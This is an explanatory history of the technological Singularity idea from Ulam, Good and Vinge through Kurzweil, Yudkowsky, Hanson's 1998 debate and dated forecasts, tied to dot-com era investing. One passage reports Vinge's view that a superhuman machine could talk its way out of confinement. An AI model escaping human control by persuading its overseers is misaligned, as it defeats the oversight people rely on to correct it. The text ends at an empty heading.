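# The technological Singularity in the tech culture of the 1990s and 2000s, and its role in investor thinking

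## What is the technological Singularity, and where did the idea come from?

The technological Singularity is the expected point at which an intelligence greater than human makes progress too fast or too strange for people to follow. That intelligence could be a computer, a computer network together with its users, or a person with an enhanced brain. Vernor Vinge (1944–2024), a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, first published the idea under that name in 1983 and made the best-known argument for it in 1993. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil later brought a version based on growth curves to a much larger audience.

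By the end of the 1990s, the word had entered technologists' vocabulary. Stewart Brand reported in *The Singularity* (1999) that many people, including the computer designer Danny Hillis, used it as shorthand for the acceleration they saw coming. This was during the dot-com boom, when internet and technology shares rose from about 1995 until March 2000. Some of those who expected the Singularity were also buying shares, founding companies or saving for old age, and they had to decide what such a future was worth in money.

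### From an obituary to a novel

The earliest known use of "singularity" for technological change is one sentence in *John von Neumann* (1958), an obituary of the computing pioneer by his friend, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam. Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human life as people knew it could not continue. He gave no date for the conversation and paraphrased it, so the word may have been von Neumann's or his own. In mathematics, a function takes almost every possible value arbitrarily close to an essential singularity, but it is unknown whether either man meant the term so exactly. Ulam did not mention machines more intelligent than people.

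I. J. Good, a British statistician, supplied the mechanism, in which intelligent machines design better ones. He sketched an early version in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). Evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby, but only about the last million were spent on human forms. Good inferred that the main difficulty was in reaching the lower levels of intelligence. If engineers could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, they could build one with that of a baby at many times the expense, and a baby Newton for a little more money. They would educate this machine, teach it how it was made and ask it to design a larger and cheaper one. Science would then develop "explosively", meaning far faster than it ever had. Good guessed that this would happen in 1978. He allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he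 thought this unlikely, and he expected even machines below that ceiling to transform scientific research and trading methods.

Three years later, Good condensed this into an argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). The philosopher David Chalmers treats that argument as the basic statement of the case in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow that left human intelligence far behind. People would never need to invent anything again, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before 2000,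 and he expected it to contain vast artificial neural circuits. He also held that the survival of mankind depended on building one early.

Vinge applied the word "singularity" to this mechanism. His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists a column in the January 1983 issue of *Omni* magazine as his first attempt at the subject in print. In the column, he compared the coming change to the centre of a black hole, which physicists also call a singularity. Physicists' theories cannot make predictions there, and light from inside the surrounding boundary, the event horizon, cannot reach an observer outside. In a 2005 talk to programmers, *Hardware Trends and Software Futures*, Vinge said he had both the mathematical and the physical sense in mind. In his usage, the rules change and what follows is harder to predict, but nothing has to become infinite.

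Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime* (1986) turned the idea into a mystery. Its characters have travelled forward in time inside "bobbles", force fields in which time stands still, and they come out to find the Earth empty. According to Kirkus Reviews, the disappearance happens in the 23rd century and the action takes place 50 million years later. The survivors work out that inventions that had once taken years were taking months and then days just before the end, when the record stops. They never learn for certain what happened because, by the book's logic, minds like theirs could not understand it. In an afterword, Vinge made the prediction in earnest, for a much earlier date than in the story. The Libertarian Futurist Society (1987) told its members that he expected a change in the human animal that they might live through.

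### The argument of 1993

In March 1993 Vinge set out the full case at a symposium in Ohio sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) opens with the forecast that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. *Whole Earth Review* printed a slightly different version, *Technological Singularity*, that winter.

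He began with four routes to a mind greater than human:

- engineers build computers that are "awake" and more intelligent than people;
- a large computer network, together with its users, "wakes up" as a single intelligence;
- the link between a person and a computer becomes so close that the pair counts as superhuman;
- biologists improve the human brain itself.

Vinge was more confident because there were several routes to the Singularity and any one of them would be enough. He did not think artificial intelligence was the likeliest. Starting from people, which he called intelligence amplification, ought to be easier because evolution has already solved the hardest problems in them. The internet was the fastest-moving part of this approach, though few people outside universities had used it yet. Vinge wrote that people vastly underestimated its power and that it might bring on the Singularity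 before anything else did.

All the routes except the biological one depend on better computer hardware. Hardware had improved along a remarkably steady curve for decades, and largely on that basis Vinge said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. The best-known form of this trend is Moore's law. Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of the chipmaker Intel, observed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he changed the period to two years. Such growth is exponential, meaning that the quantity multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. At the two-year rate, a chip with one million transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing, is followed by one with 32 million after ten years, about a billion after twenty, and about 33 billion after thirty. Half of those 33 billion are added in the last two years,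 which is why people who expect growth by a constant amount underestimate such a curve. But Moore's law describes only the number of components on a chip, and making a machine think also requires the right software. Vinge expected many false starts in developing that software, so he thought machines would match people only after their hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain.

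Animals adapt mostly at the pace of natural selection, which tests every change in the world itself. People can test ideas in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge argued that a mind that ran such tests much faster still would be as far from us as we are from animals. It could also work on designing its own successor, so each new generation should arrive sooner than the one before.

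Whether machines that design their successors would produce a singularity depends on how quickly the design work gets harder. Suppose a machine takes two years to design a successor that works twice as fast. If each later design is equally hard, the next takes one year, the one after that six months, and the whole endless series fits into four years. That would be a singularity in the strict mathematical sense. If each design is instead twice as hard as the last, the extra speed and the extra difficulty cancel out. Every generation then takes two years, and the result is exponential growth of the sort that chipmakers already had. If difficulty rises faster still, progress slows down. Vinge saw "no reason" why the acceleration should not happen, but he didn't estimate how fast the difficulty would rise, which his argument requires.

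Vinge distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind running very fast, from "strong superhumanity", a mind of a better kind. He thought speed alone was not enough, and asked whether a thousand years of thinking would give a dog one human insight. He expected strong superhumanity to force people to discard the models they use to predict the world. In *Singular Visionary*, a 1995 interview with Kevin Kelly of *Wired* magazine, he said the closest comparison to the Singularity was the rise of the human race among the animals. He wrote in the 1993 paper that without superhuman minds there would be no Singularity, only a glut of technical riches that society never properly absorbed.

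This last step makes the forecast hard to act on. Vinge offered a date for the Singularity but denied that anyone could say much about what comes after it, and the value of most long-term plans depends on what comes after. He accepted this consequence in a later talk, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (2007), where he remarked that his definition makes long-term thinking impractical almost by itself.

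He named signs that the Singularity was approaching. Automation would take over higher and higher jobs, until only a small and shrinking elite did truly productive work. Ideas would also spread faster. Radical ideas had once taken decades to sink in, but now seemed to take about eighteen months. He did not expect governments to stop the process, because every advance in automation brings such an economic and military advantage that a country that banned it would only hand the lead to another. He also doubted that a superhuman machine could be kept locked up, since a prisoner who thought a million times faster than his guards would eventually talk his way out.

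### How it might not happen

In his 1993 paper, Vinge allowed that the Singularity might never come if either of two philosophical objections was right. Roger Penrose held that human understanding goes beyond anything a computer can compute, and John Searle held that running a program is not enough for understanding. Vinge probably conceded too much to Searle, because a machine that designed better machines would still set off Good's intelligence explosion even if it understood nothing in Searle's sense.

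The doubt about hardware is easier to quantify. In August 1992 the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines held a workshop on how to build a machine that thinks. Some participants believed that the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the human brain's power. The majority accepted the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years. Others suspected that a single nerve cell does far more computing than most people assume, in which case the gap might be a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubles every two years, the smaller gap would close in about 20 years, around 2012, and the larger in about 66, around 2058.

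Vinge doubted that the trend would last long enough to close the larger gap. Chips grow more complex with each generation, and without help from intelligent machines, their designers would eventually be unable to cope. In that case, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s. The world would have some very powerful hardware, but none of it would ever wake up. People would probably remember the period as a golden age, although it would also be the end of progress.

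He returned to the question twice in the following decade. In 2005 he told the programmers not to trust any extrapolation of a trend, however sophisticated, because exponential growth can collapse, level off or continue. He also proposed, half-jokingly, a law that the best possible software improves only with the logarithm of hardware power. Each doubling of computing power would then add the same amount of usefulness, so a thousandfold gain in hardware would add only about ten such increments.

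In his 2007 talk, Vinge described an "Age of Failed Dreams" that begins with software. Large projects fail so badly that no amount of money can hide it. Customers then stop asking for faster chips that nobody can use, manufacturers slow down their plans, and Moore's law ends before reaching any physical limit. In this account, Moore's law depends on buyers as much as on engineers. Vinge pictured old people in 2040 wandering around asking where the Singularity was, but he still considered the Singularity the most likely non-catastrophic future.

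### Money and the boom

Kelly also asked Vinge in 1995 where he would go with a round-trip ticket through time. Vinge said he would go fifty years ahead, because either the Singularity would have happened by then or he would learn why it could not. He added that the information might be profitable if he came back.

Investors who shared his expectation had no such ticket, and their reasoning depends on some terms from finance. The present value of a future payment is what it is worth today, after discounting for the wait and the risk. At 5 per cent a year, $100 due in ten years is worth about $61 now. A share is a claim on a company's future profits, so in principle its price is the present value of what those profits will bring its owner. The real interest rate is the interest rate minus inflation, so a savings account that pays 5 per cent while prices rise by 3 per cent earns about 2 per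 cent in real terms. A bubble is a rise in price that the asset's likely earnings cannot justify and that depends on buyers hoping to sell to someone else for more. Economists disagree about whether anyone can reliably recognise a bubble before it bursts.

The stock market's rise and fall gave people reason to argue about these ideas. In April 1993, a month after Vinge's lecture, the physics laboratory CERN put the software of the World Wide Web into the public domain, and within a few years easy-to-use browsers had brought the internet into offices and homes. Netscape, which made one of these browsers, went public in August 1995, and its share price more than doubled on the first day. Hundreds of internet companies followed, many without profits. Enthusiasts spoke of a New Economy, in which information technology had permanently raised growth and weakened the business cycle. The Nasdaq Composite,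 a share index heavy with technology companies, rose nearly sevenfold, from about 750 at the end of 1994 to 5,049 at the close on 10 March 2000. By 9 October 2002 it had fallen 78 per cent to 1,114, and it did not close above its old peak until April 2015.

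## What did technologists mean by the Singularity around 2000?

When the Nasdaq peaked in March 2000, technologists were using "the Singularity" for at least three claims. Kurzweil meant that technology keeps accelerating along a curve. Vinge meant that nobody can see beyond the arrival of minds greater than human. Good had described a runaway chain of machines designing better machines, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist who was then 20, had taken up that idea. The differences matter to investors, who can factor a steady curve into a share's valuation but can't do the same with an unknowable future. If progress will suddenly run away, the date when that happens matters more than the trend before it.

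### Three claims under one name

In a 2007 essay on the blog of the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky separated the claims into three schools: Accelerating Change, the Event Horizon and the Intelligence Explosion. He gave each school a core claim and a strong claim. He thought the core claims support each other, but the strong claims tend to contradict each other.

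The core claim of Accelerating Change is that people expect about as much change as they have already seen in their lives, and that they are wrong because new technology speeds up further development. The strong claim is that change follows smooth curves, so forecasters can say fairly precisely when a technology such as AI will arrive. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, went further and argued that the rate of growth also rises. Each generation of tools helps to build the next, success attracts more money, and when a method such as shrinking transistors reaches its limit, another replaces it. He estimated that the overall rate of progress was doubling every decade. If the rate at the end of each decade is applied to the whole decade, the 21st century will contain about 20,000 years of progress at the pace of 2000.

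Kurzweil's Singularity is the nearly vertical part of this curve. He accepted that growth stays finite there and that the curve has no mathematical break. But an ordinary exponential curve has the same shape everywhere, so where it seems to turn upwards depends on the scale of the graph. A lasting slowdown in the growth of computing power per dollar, with no new method to take over, would refute the strong claim for computers. It is much harder to say what would refute the claim for progress in general, because progress has no agreed unit.

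The Event Horizon is Vinge's idea that minds better than ours would make the future stranger than most science fiction, because all technology so far has come from human brains. In the strong version, that future is absolutely unpredictable. Yudkowsky illustrated this with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Anyone who could predict its moves could play chess as well as it did. But a spectator who could not predict a single move could still predict that Deep Blue would beat almost anybody. One reliable forecast of what a superhuman mind would achieve would therefore refute the strong version, even if no one could predict how it would do so. Kurzweil rejected the strong version. He thought people could think abstractly enough to make meaningful statements about life after the Singularity.

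The Intelligence Explosion starts from Good's observation that intelligence produces technology, which could then improve intelligence. In the strong version, each improvement triggers more than one further improvement of similar size on average, as in a nuclear chain reaction. If each improvement leads to 0.9 others, the process dies out after a total of ten, counting the first. If each leads to 1.1, the fiftieth round alone produces about 117 improvements, and the growth continues until it meets a physical limit. The strong version would fail if machines as able as the best engineers worked on their own design for years and the difficulty of improving it rose faster than their ability.

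As an example of a contradiction, Yudkowsky describes a forecaster who extends Moore's law past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to predict what computers will be like in 2099. Such a forecast is impossible under the strong Event Horizon and too low under the strong Intelligence Explosion, in which the computers' designers would by then be thinking at the speed of transistors. Kurzweil's own essay has this problem, since he imagined scientists a million times more intelligent than today's making a century of progress in an hour, but also gave figures for the end of the century.

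Yudkowsky had already made part of this point during the boom. In December 1999 Max More, a philosopher who had co-founded the Extropian movement, asked on its email list whether record prices for technology shares were a sign of acceleration. Yudkowsky (1999) replied that, as a Singularitarian, he had no expectations about the market either way. He wrote that people had begun to connect the Singularity with graphs after Moravec used Moore's law to calculate when computers would match the brain. For Yudkowsky, the Singularity was the rise of greater-than-human intelligence, whenever that became possible, and the graphs were only tools for predicting it. If he was right, neither a rise nor a crash in the Nasdaq was evidence about the Singularity itself.

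### The people who used the word

The Extropians, many of them libertarians, favoured using technology to extend human life and abilities. They debated the Singularity more than anyone else, but even they did not agree on a definition. An old Extropian FAQ defined it as the time when technology develops fastest, just before it starts to slow down. Yudkowsky complained that the FAQ gave no argument for this definition.

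Many Extropians also followed the Foresight Institute, which Eric Drexler and Christine Peterson founded in 1986 to prepare for nanotechnology, the building of objects atom by atom. Nanotechnology could supply the hardware for a superhuman mind and allow that mind to remake the world quickly. But the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 1998 that nanotechnology alone would not bring a Singularity, because humans would still have to solve enormous design problems, and Vinge agreed with him.

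Science fiction and the technology press brought the word to a wider public. Kelly was an editor at *Wired*, and Vinge's novels had a following among programmers. In August 2001, *Vinge and the Singularity*, a post by mindpixel on the technology site Slashdot, pointed readers to a New York Times profile of Vinge. The post described the Singularity as an event in which machines suddenly exceed human intelligence and the future becomes completely unpredictable, which treats two of the three claims as one.

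"Singularitarian" changed meaning during the 1990s. The Extropian Mark Plus coined it in 1991 for anyone who believed in the concept of a Singularity. By the end of the decade it meant an activist. In April 1999 Yudkowsky (1999) announced an email list for people who wanted to bring about the Singularity as fast as possible. He reported three complaints about the Extropians' own list: it had too little practical discussion, too many poor posts, and no members with the resources to act. The new list excluded discussion of ethics and of whether a future was desirable in principle. He hoped to attract "Internet tycoons". Since Singularitarians had more brains than money, he was willing to relax the entry standards for any interested millionaire.

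The following year Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute, and within months he began to worry that a highly intelligent machine would not automatically be benevolent. In 2005 Kurzweil gave the word "Singularitarian" a milder sense again, defining it as someone who understands the Singularity and has thought about what it means for their own life.

### The debate of 1998

Robin Hanson, an economist then at Berkeley, thought discussions of the Singularity wandered too much for anyone to examine the idea properly, so he organised a debate about Vinge's version alone. He invited 34 people to comment, and 13 did (Hanson, *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*). Vinge answered them, and for two weeks in September 1998 anyone could join in on the Extropians list. Hanson's notice to the list gave a limit of 1,500 words per comment (Hanson, 1998). The invited economists Hal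 Varian and Brad De Long did not contribute, and neither did Good. Fifteen years later, eight of the comments appeared in a book as *A critical discussion of Vinge's singularity concept* (Brin, Broderick and colleagues, 2013).

Hanson disputed the idea that smarter minds must produce still smarter minds ever faster. He argued that this assumes each 1 per cent gain in intelligence is as hard to achieve as the last, when people usually make the easiest improvements first. Schools teach the most valuable concepts early, and factory workers learn more slowly as they gain experience. Computers had made chip designers far more capable for decades without speeding up Moore's law, because the chips became harder to design. Hanson added that a mind that calculates faster makes some kinds of production cheaper, which raises output once but gives no reason to expect faster growth afterwards.

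More had no doubt that engineers would eventually build a machine as intelligent as a person. He questioned the two steps that come next, the first of which is from human-level AI to superintelligence. People already have human-level intelligence, he pointed out, and cognitive scientists have not used it to make themselves much smarter. A fast artificial mind would still have to run experiments and wait for the results.

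More's objection to the second step, from superintelligence to a transformed world, was economic. He argued that to change much, a superintelligence would need plenty of money and the cooperation of people, companies and other machines, most of them slower than itself. Businesses had used computers for decades before productivity visibly improved, because they first had to reorganise their work around computers. More concluded, "I expect a Surge, not a Singularity." His argument is stronger for factories, laws and laboratories than for work that consists only of software, which a company can copy in seconds. More granted that the pace would depend on how many superintelligences there were and how far they outperformed people. He thought the most likely scenario was a closer integration of people and machines, in which superintelligence could spread quickly, but he expected economic forces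 and institutions to slow its effects even then.

Alexander Chislenko, another Extropian, objected to extrapolating growth curves. Forecasters had extrapolated population and then energy use, and growth in both had slowed. They next extrapolated the expansion into space and, before that had time to slow, computer memory and speed. He suspected that people always choose the quantity that is about to peak, because it is the most exciting at the time. He had once worked out with his son when the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if his height kept doubling every five years. Vinge accepted the general point but thought computing was a special case, because there is a plausible connection between powerful computers and superhuman intelligence.

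Several commentators rejected the claim that the future after the Singularity is unknowable. Bostrom wrote that if it were, nobody would have a reason to try to make the Singularity go well. He thought people could say a good deal about a superintelligence from the values its makers gave it. The physicist Michael Nielsen noted that predictions can be more or less certain, as when one candidate is the clear favourite in an election. Even a dominant AI could not send signals faster than light or solve certain problems that mathematicians have proved intractable. Hanson rejected Vinge's comparison of people with goldfish. A goldfish cannot understand people because it cannot think abstractly, but people can, and they can learn about minds quite unlike their own. He thought the future gets gradually harder to predict with distance, rather than becoming impossible to predict beyond a certain point,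 as Vinge held. He complained that the idea of an "unknowable" future had stopped many intelligent people from thinking any further.

In reply, Vinge reduced his position to two claims. The first was that superhuman intelligence looked plausible if technical progress continued for another few years, and the second was that it would bring progress harder for people to understand than past progress. He remarked that his earlier critics had mostly doubted that machines could equal people, whereas these critics mostly doubted that superhumans would be unknowable. His intuition still favoured the stronger claim, but he increasingly found a more moderate picture plausible. In it, the conscious part of a superhuman mind is not much deeper than a person's but draws on an unconscious of far greater capacity, so the creature would resemble a human with extraordinarily good intuition.

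Vinge also proposed watching how programmers built their largest systems. If they kept specifying every step, he would bet that software would fail and the Singularity would not happen. If they turned to less predictable methods modelled on biology, he thought the Singularity was probably coming, and that in ten or fifteen years people might best describe the most powerful systems as animals. His guess about method was good, since engineers now train the leading AI systems, which are large neural networks, instead of writing out their behaviour line by line.

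Hanson was not satisfied. In a post to the list, *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims*, he argued that the disagreement was about speed. Most people would accept that minds could transform the world beyond recognition over a billion years, but Vinge expected it to take a few years and had offered little analysis to support that. Hanson eventually gave up, writing that Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes would come with superhumans, and that Vinge would not defend his views on their timing. This was a fair criticism, since Vinge's two points contain no growth rate and only a vague date.

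Other participants tried to supply the missing economics. *Re: Singularity: been there, done that* restated the Singularity as very fast economic growth, supposing that investments in improving computer labour would bring very large returns, so that each extra unit would add more to output than the last. The cryptographer Hal Finney argued that within decades there would be more computing power in machines than in human brains. Hanson calculated that, if so, the economy might settle into doubling about every two years, and he was not sure that this was fast enough for Vinge. That is growth of 41 per cent a year, roughly ten times the rate of the world economy at the time. Even the sceptical side of the debate therefore allowed for a future in which ordinary share valuations would not hold.

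### Joy and the Stanford symposium

The argument reached the general public through Bill Joy, a co-founder and the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, whose computers ran much of the internet. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) warned readers of *Wired* that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology might make people an endangered species. He dated his unease to the autumn of 1998, when he met Kurzweil in a hotel bar at a conference held by George Gilder, a technology writer whose newsletter recommended shares. Joy mainly feared things that copy themselves, such as an engineered virus or a tiny robot, because a single person could release one and nobody could call it back. He proposed "relinquishment", meaning that researchers should give up the most dangerous lines of work. By July, Joy had repeated his warning on CNN and at several forums of the Aspen Institute, according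 to the supercomputing director Sid Karin (2000).

Kurzweil often appeared beside Joy as the optimist. He opposed relinquishment, but he usually ended up defending Joy's view that the technologies were possible. When a Nobel laureate told a panel that self-replicating nanotechnology was a hundred years away, Kurzweil answered that this was a reasonable estimate at the current rate of progress. But he said the rate was doubling every decade, so the same amount of progress would take 25 years.

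On 1 April 2000, three weeks after the Nasdaq's peak, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter brought the main figures together at Stanford to discuss whether "spiritual robots" would replace humanity by 2100. The phrase came from Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. In an announcement forwarded by Doug Engelbart (2000), the inventor of the computer mouse, the organisers insisted that Kurzweil's and Moravec's recent books were not the work of crackpots, but called the scenarios surrealistic and often shocking. The other main speakers were Joy and John Holland, the inventor of genetic algorithms. Kelly, a panel member, later wrote in The Technium's *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?* that the question was serious.

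The speakers disagreed about how fast machine intelligence would advance and how dangerous it would be. Holland thought progress would be slow because the field lacked theory. He compared machine intelligence to fusion power, on which governments had spent billions over five decades without getting very far. John Koza, who bred computer programs by a process like natural selection, estimated that imitating one second of brain activity took a million billion operations. Kurzweil answered that a program needs to learn a skill only once, after which anyone can copy it. He was less convincing when he said that software in general was also improving exponentially. When Holland asked for evidence, Kurzweil mentioned only better tools for programmers.

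Moravec responded to Joy's warning in a talk available on organism.earth as *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100*. He said that knowledge of dynamite had spread everywhere and societies had learned to cope with it, much as organisms evolved immune systems after the first pathogens appeared. He put the chance of stopping the new technologies at "essentially zero", because they need no special materials and a company that makes one process slightly better will grow at its rivals' expense. The comparison with dynamite does not fully answer Joy, because a virus, unlike dynamite, can keep spreading after its release.

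The Foresight Institute's *Controversial "Spiritual Robots" Debate now Online* praised the event as the best academic debate on machine intelligence in years. But Hofstadter had not invited anyone who held that intelligence requires a biological brain, so nobody on the stage disputed that thinking machines were possible in principle. Raj Reddy, who founded the Robotics Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, dismissed the forecasts of Joy, Kurzweil and Moravec on economic grounds. According to Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligentsia*, he did not believe that society would invest billions of dollars in robots that exceed human abilities. The objection was reasonable at the time, but companies have since spent far more than that trying to build superhuman AI.

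### Lanier and the charge of religion

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and pioneer of virtual reality, objected to this outlook. Lanier (2000) wrote that he had been part of the computer revolution for twenty years without accepting its dogma, and that the revolution was now "taking over the economy". In the full essay, *One Half a Manifesto*, he called the dogma "cybernetic totalism". Its adherents think that patterns of information are the best way to understand reality, that people are no more than such patterns, and that subjective experience is unreal or unimportant. These and other beliefs lead them to expect a cataclysm brought about by computers.

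Lanier's most practical objection was about software. Computers had become vastly faster, but software had not improved in the same way. Vinge had raised the same possibility in 1998, and it was the best technical argument against an early Singularity in 2000. Lanier also disliked the belief that the outcome was certain. In the conclusion of *One Half a Manifesto*, published on Edge, he compared this "doctrine of historical predestination" to those of history's worst ideologies, with Marxism as his example. Kurzweil responded on Edge in *One Half an Argument*, where he agreed that it was wrong to treat subjective experience as unreal or unimportant.

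The Extropians recognised their own views in Lanier's essay, and some of them liked it. Jim Fehlinger (2000) told their mailing list that Lanier was criticising what its members called Singularitarian thinking. Dan Fabulich (2000) called the essay an excellent summary. The neuroscientist Anders Sandberg (2000) was less impressed overall, but conceded that a great deal of writing about the technological end of history was badly thought out, including some of his own.

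Lanier called this expectation "eschatology", the theological term for the doctrine of the last things. The science fiction writer Ken MacLeod's phrase, "the rapture for nerds", became better known. It refers to the Christian belief that the faithful will rise to heaven before the end of the world. In Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, the journalist John Horgan cited Yudkowsky's beliefs and a geneticist's belief in the resurrection of Jesus as examples of preposterous things that smart people believe.

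Scholars have made the comparison with religion more carefully. The historian David Noble argued in *The Religion of Technology* (1997) that since the Middle Ages many Western inventors had hoped to use technology to recover the perfection that Adam lost, and he traced this hope into AI research. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), the religion scholar Robert Geraci compared the popular books of Moravec and Kurzweil with ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses. He found the same main elements in both: dissatisfaction with the present world, the expectation of a new one, and new bodies to live in there.

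Other scholars put less weight on religion. In *The Visioneers* (2013), the historian Patrick McCray placed Drexler in a line of technologists who promoted space colonies and nanotechnology as answers to the 1970s fear that growth had reached its limits. The anthropologist Abou Farman studied people seeking to live indefinitely, and in *On Not Dying* (2020) he treated their hopes as a product of secular culture, in which death is final unless technology can prevent it.

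Believers had two replies to the comparison with religion. Kurzweil said that his forecasts came from data on computing, which anyone could check. Yudkowsky, in his essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, mocked "geek religion" as a fourth meaning of the Singularity, invented by people who had understood none of the other three. Both replies are sound but incomplete. A likeness to religion may explain why an idea attracts people, but it does not show that the idea is false, and Good's argument contains nothing supernatural. The likeness is still a reason to check the arguments more strictly, because people examine welcome conclusions less closely.

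Vinge admitted in 1998 that he suspected he had come to the subject hoping that logic and technology would lead to conclusions that met some inner need. He wanted to agree with Yudkowsky's contribution to the debate, which presented the Singularity as both good and practically inevitable. But he noticed that many of the most successful ideologies had combined the same two claims, whether or not they were true. He recommended watching events and comparing them with the scenarios.

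## When did they expect it, and on what grounds?

Most of the dated forecasts that technologists made between 1988 and 2005 put the decisive event before 2050, and several put it before 2030. Someone who was 35 in 2000 and believed the nearer dates would have expected it before retiring at 65. But the forecasters were dating different events: a computer with the raw power of a brain, a machine that thinks like a person, a superhuman mind, or an economy that doubles every few weeks.

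Moravec (2004) recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that for his book *Mind Children* (1988) he had expected a $10,000 computer to match the brain's power by about 2020 or 2030. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) expected $1,000 machines to do so in the 2020s. Joy also reasoned from computing power in his *Wired* essay of 2000. He thought that by 2030 manufacturers would be able to mass-produce machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of the day, enough to carry out what Moravec and Kurzweil had imagined. A millionfold increase in thirty years means one doubling every 18 months.

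Vinge's range of 2005 to 2030 was for the creation of greater-than-human intelligence. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom 1998) outlined "the case for believing" that superintelligence, meaning an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, would arrive in the first third of the 21st century. In a 2008 postscript, Bostrom explained that he had chosen the word "case" deliberately and that he put the probability by 2033 below 50 per cent. *When Machines Outsmart Humans* (Bostrom 2000) made the weaker claim that human-level machine intelligence might well appear within half a century.

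The earliest date on the list was a deadline that Yudkowsky (1999) set in *The Plan to Singularity*. He proposed to build a "seed AI", a program that starts out less intelligent than a person and redesigns itself until it is more intelligent. He wanted it finished by 2010, and preferably by 2005, because he feared that somebody would otherwise develop nanotechnology first and destroy humanity in a war. He wrote that 2010 was "not the most likely date".

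Kurzweil expected a computer to pass the Turing test by 2029, convincing human judges in conversation that it was a person. According to *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), he reached this date in his 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*, by extrapolating trends to the point where computers could emulate a brain. In the same book he set the Singularity itself for 2045. He expected the machine intelligence created that year to be a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence in 2005.

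In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, Hanson (1998) told the Extropians that the world economy might switch to a much faster kind of growth within about 50 years. He worked this out in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, which he first wrote in 1998 and revised several times in 2000.

| Forecaster and year | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | A $10,000 computer matches the brain's raw power | About 2020 or 2030 |
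| Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence | Surprised if before 2005 or after 2030 |
| Bostrom, 1997 | Superintelligence | A case for the years up to 2033 |
| Moravec, 1998 | A $1,000 computer matches the brain's raw power | 2020s |
| Yudkowsky, 1999 | A self-improving AI | Target of 2010, preferably 2005 |
| Joy, 2000 | Mass-produced machines a million times as powerful as those of 2000 | 2030 |
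| Bostrom, 2000 | Human-level machine intelligence | Might well be by 2050 |
| Hanson, 2000 | The world economy starts to double in weeks | Within a century |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | A $1,000 computer matches one brain, then all human brains | About 2023, then about 2049 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | A machine passes the Turing test, then the Singularity | 2029, then 2045 |

### From the brain to a date

Moravec, Bostrom and Kurzweil all used the same calculation. They estimated how many operations per second the brain performs, looked up how many a computer of a given price performed at the time, and counted the doublings between the two.

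Moravec started with the retina, because biologists understood it well and robot vision programs did a similar job. He estimated that the retina processes about ten images a second and extracts about a million signals about edges and movement from each. A vision program needed about 100 instructions to produce one such signal, so matching the retina would take about a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec estimated that matching it would take about 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

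In 1997 a personal computer that cost a few thousand dollars could do a little over 100 MIPS. Moravec's figure was about a million times higher, or 20 doublings away. By his account, computers had doubled in power every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and every 12 months in the late 1990s. Twenty doublings from 1997 would take until 2037 at the first rate, 2027 at the second and 2017 at the third, and Moravec's forecast of the 2020s falls in the middle of that range.

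Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against chess. Deep Blue's special chips did the work of a 3-million-MIPS computer, a thirtieth of his figure for the brain, and the machine played about as well as the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. This is weak support, since Moravec had no independent measurement of that fraction and could have explained any other result the same way.

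Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and by 200 calculations a second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second. His formula for computer prices gives about 2.5 billion calculations a second for $1,000 in 2000. The brain figure is eight million times higher, or 23 doublings. At about one doubling a year, $1,000 would buy that much computing power in 2023.

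Bostrom took Moravec's 10¹⁴ as a lower bound. For an upper bound he assumed 5,000 connections per neuron, 100 signals a second and five bits per signal, which gives about 2.5 × 10¹⁷, and he rounded this to 10¹⁷. The fastest supercomputer of December 1997 could do 1.5 × 10¹² operations a second, so the lower bound was six doublings away and the upper bound about 17. Depending on whether a doubling took 12 or 18 months, supercomputers would reach the lower bound between 2004 and 2008 and the upper bound between 2015 and 2024. He added up to ten years for AI researchers to get access to such machines. Moravec had based his forecast on a $1,000 computer because he doubted that anybody would use a twenty-million-dollar one to imitate one person when millions of people were available for less.

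### What an error costs

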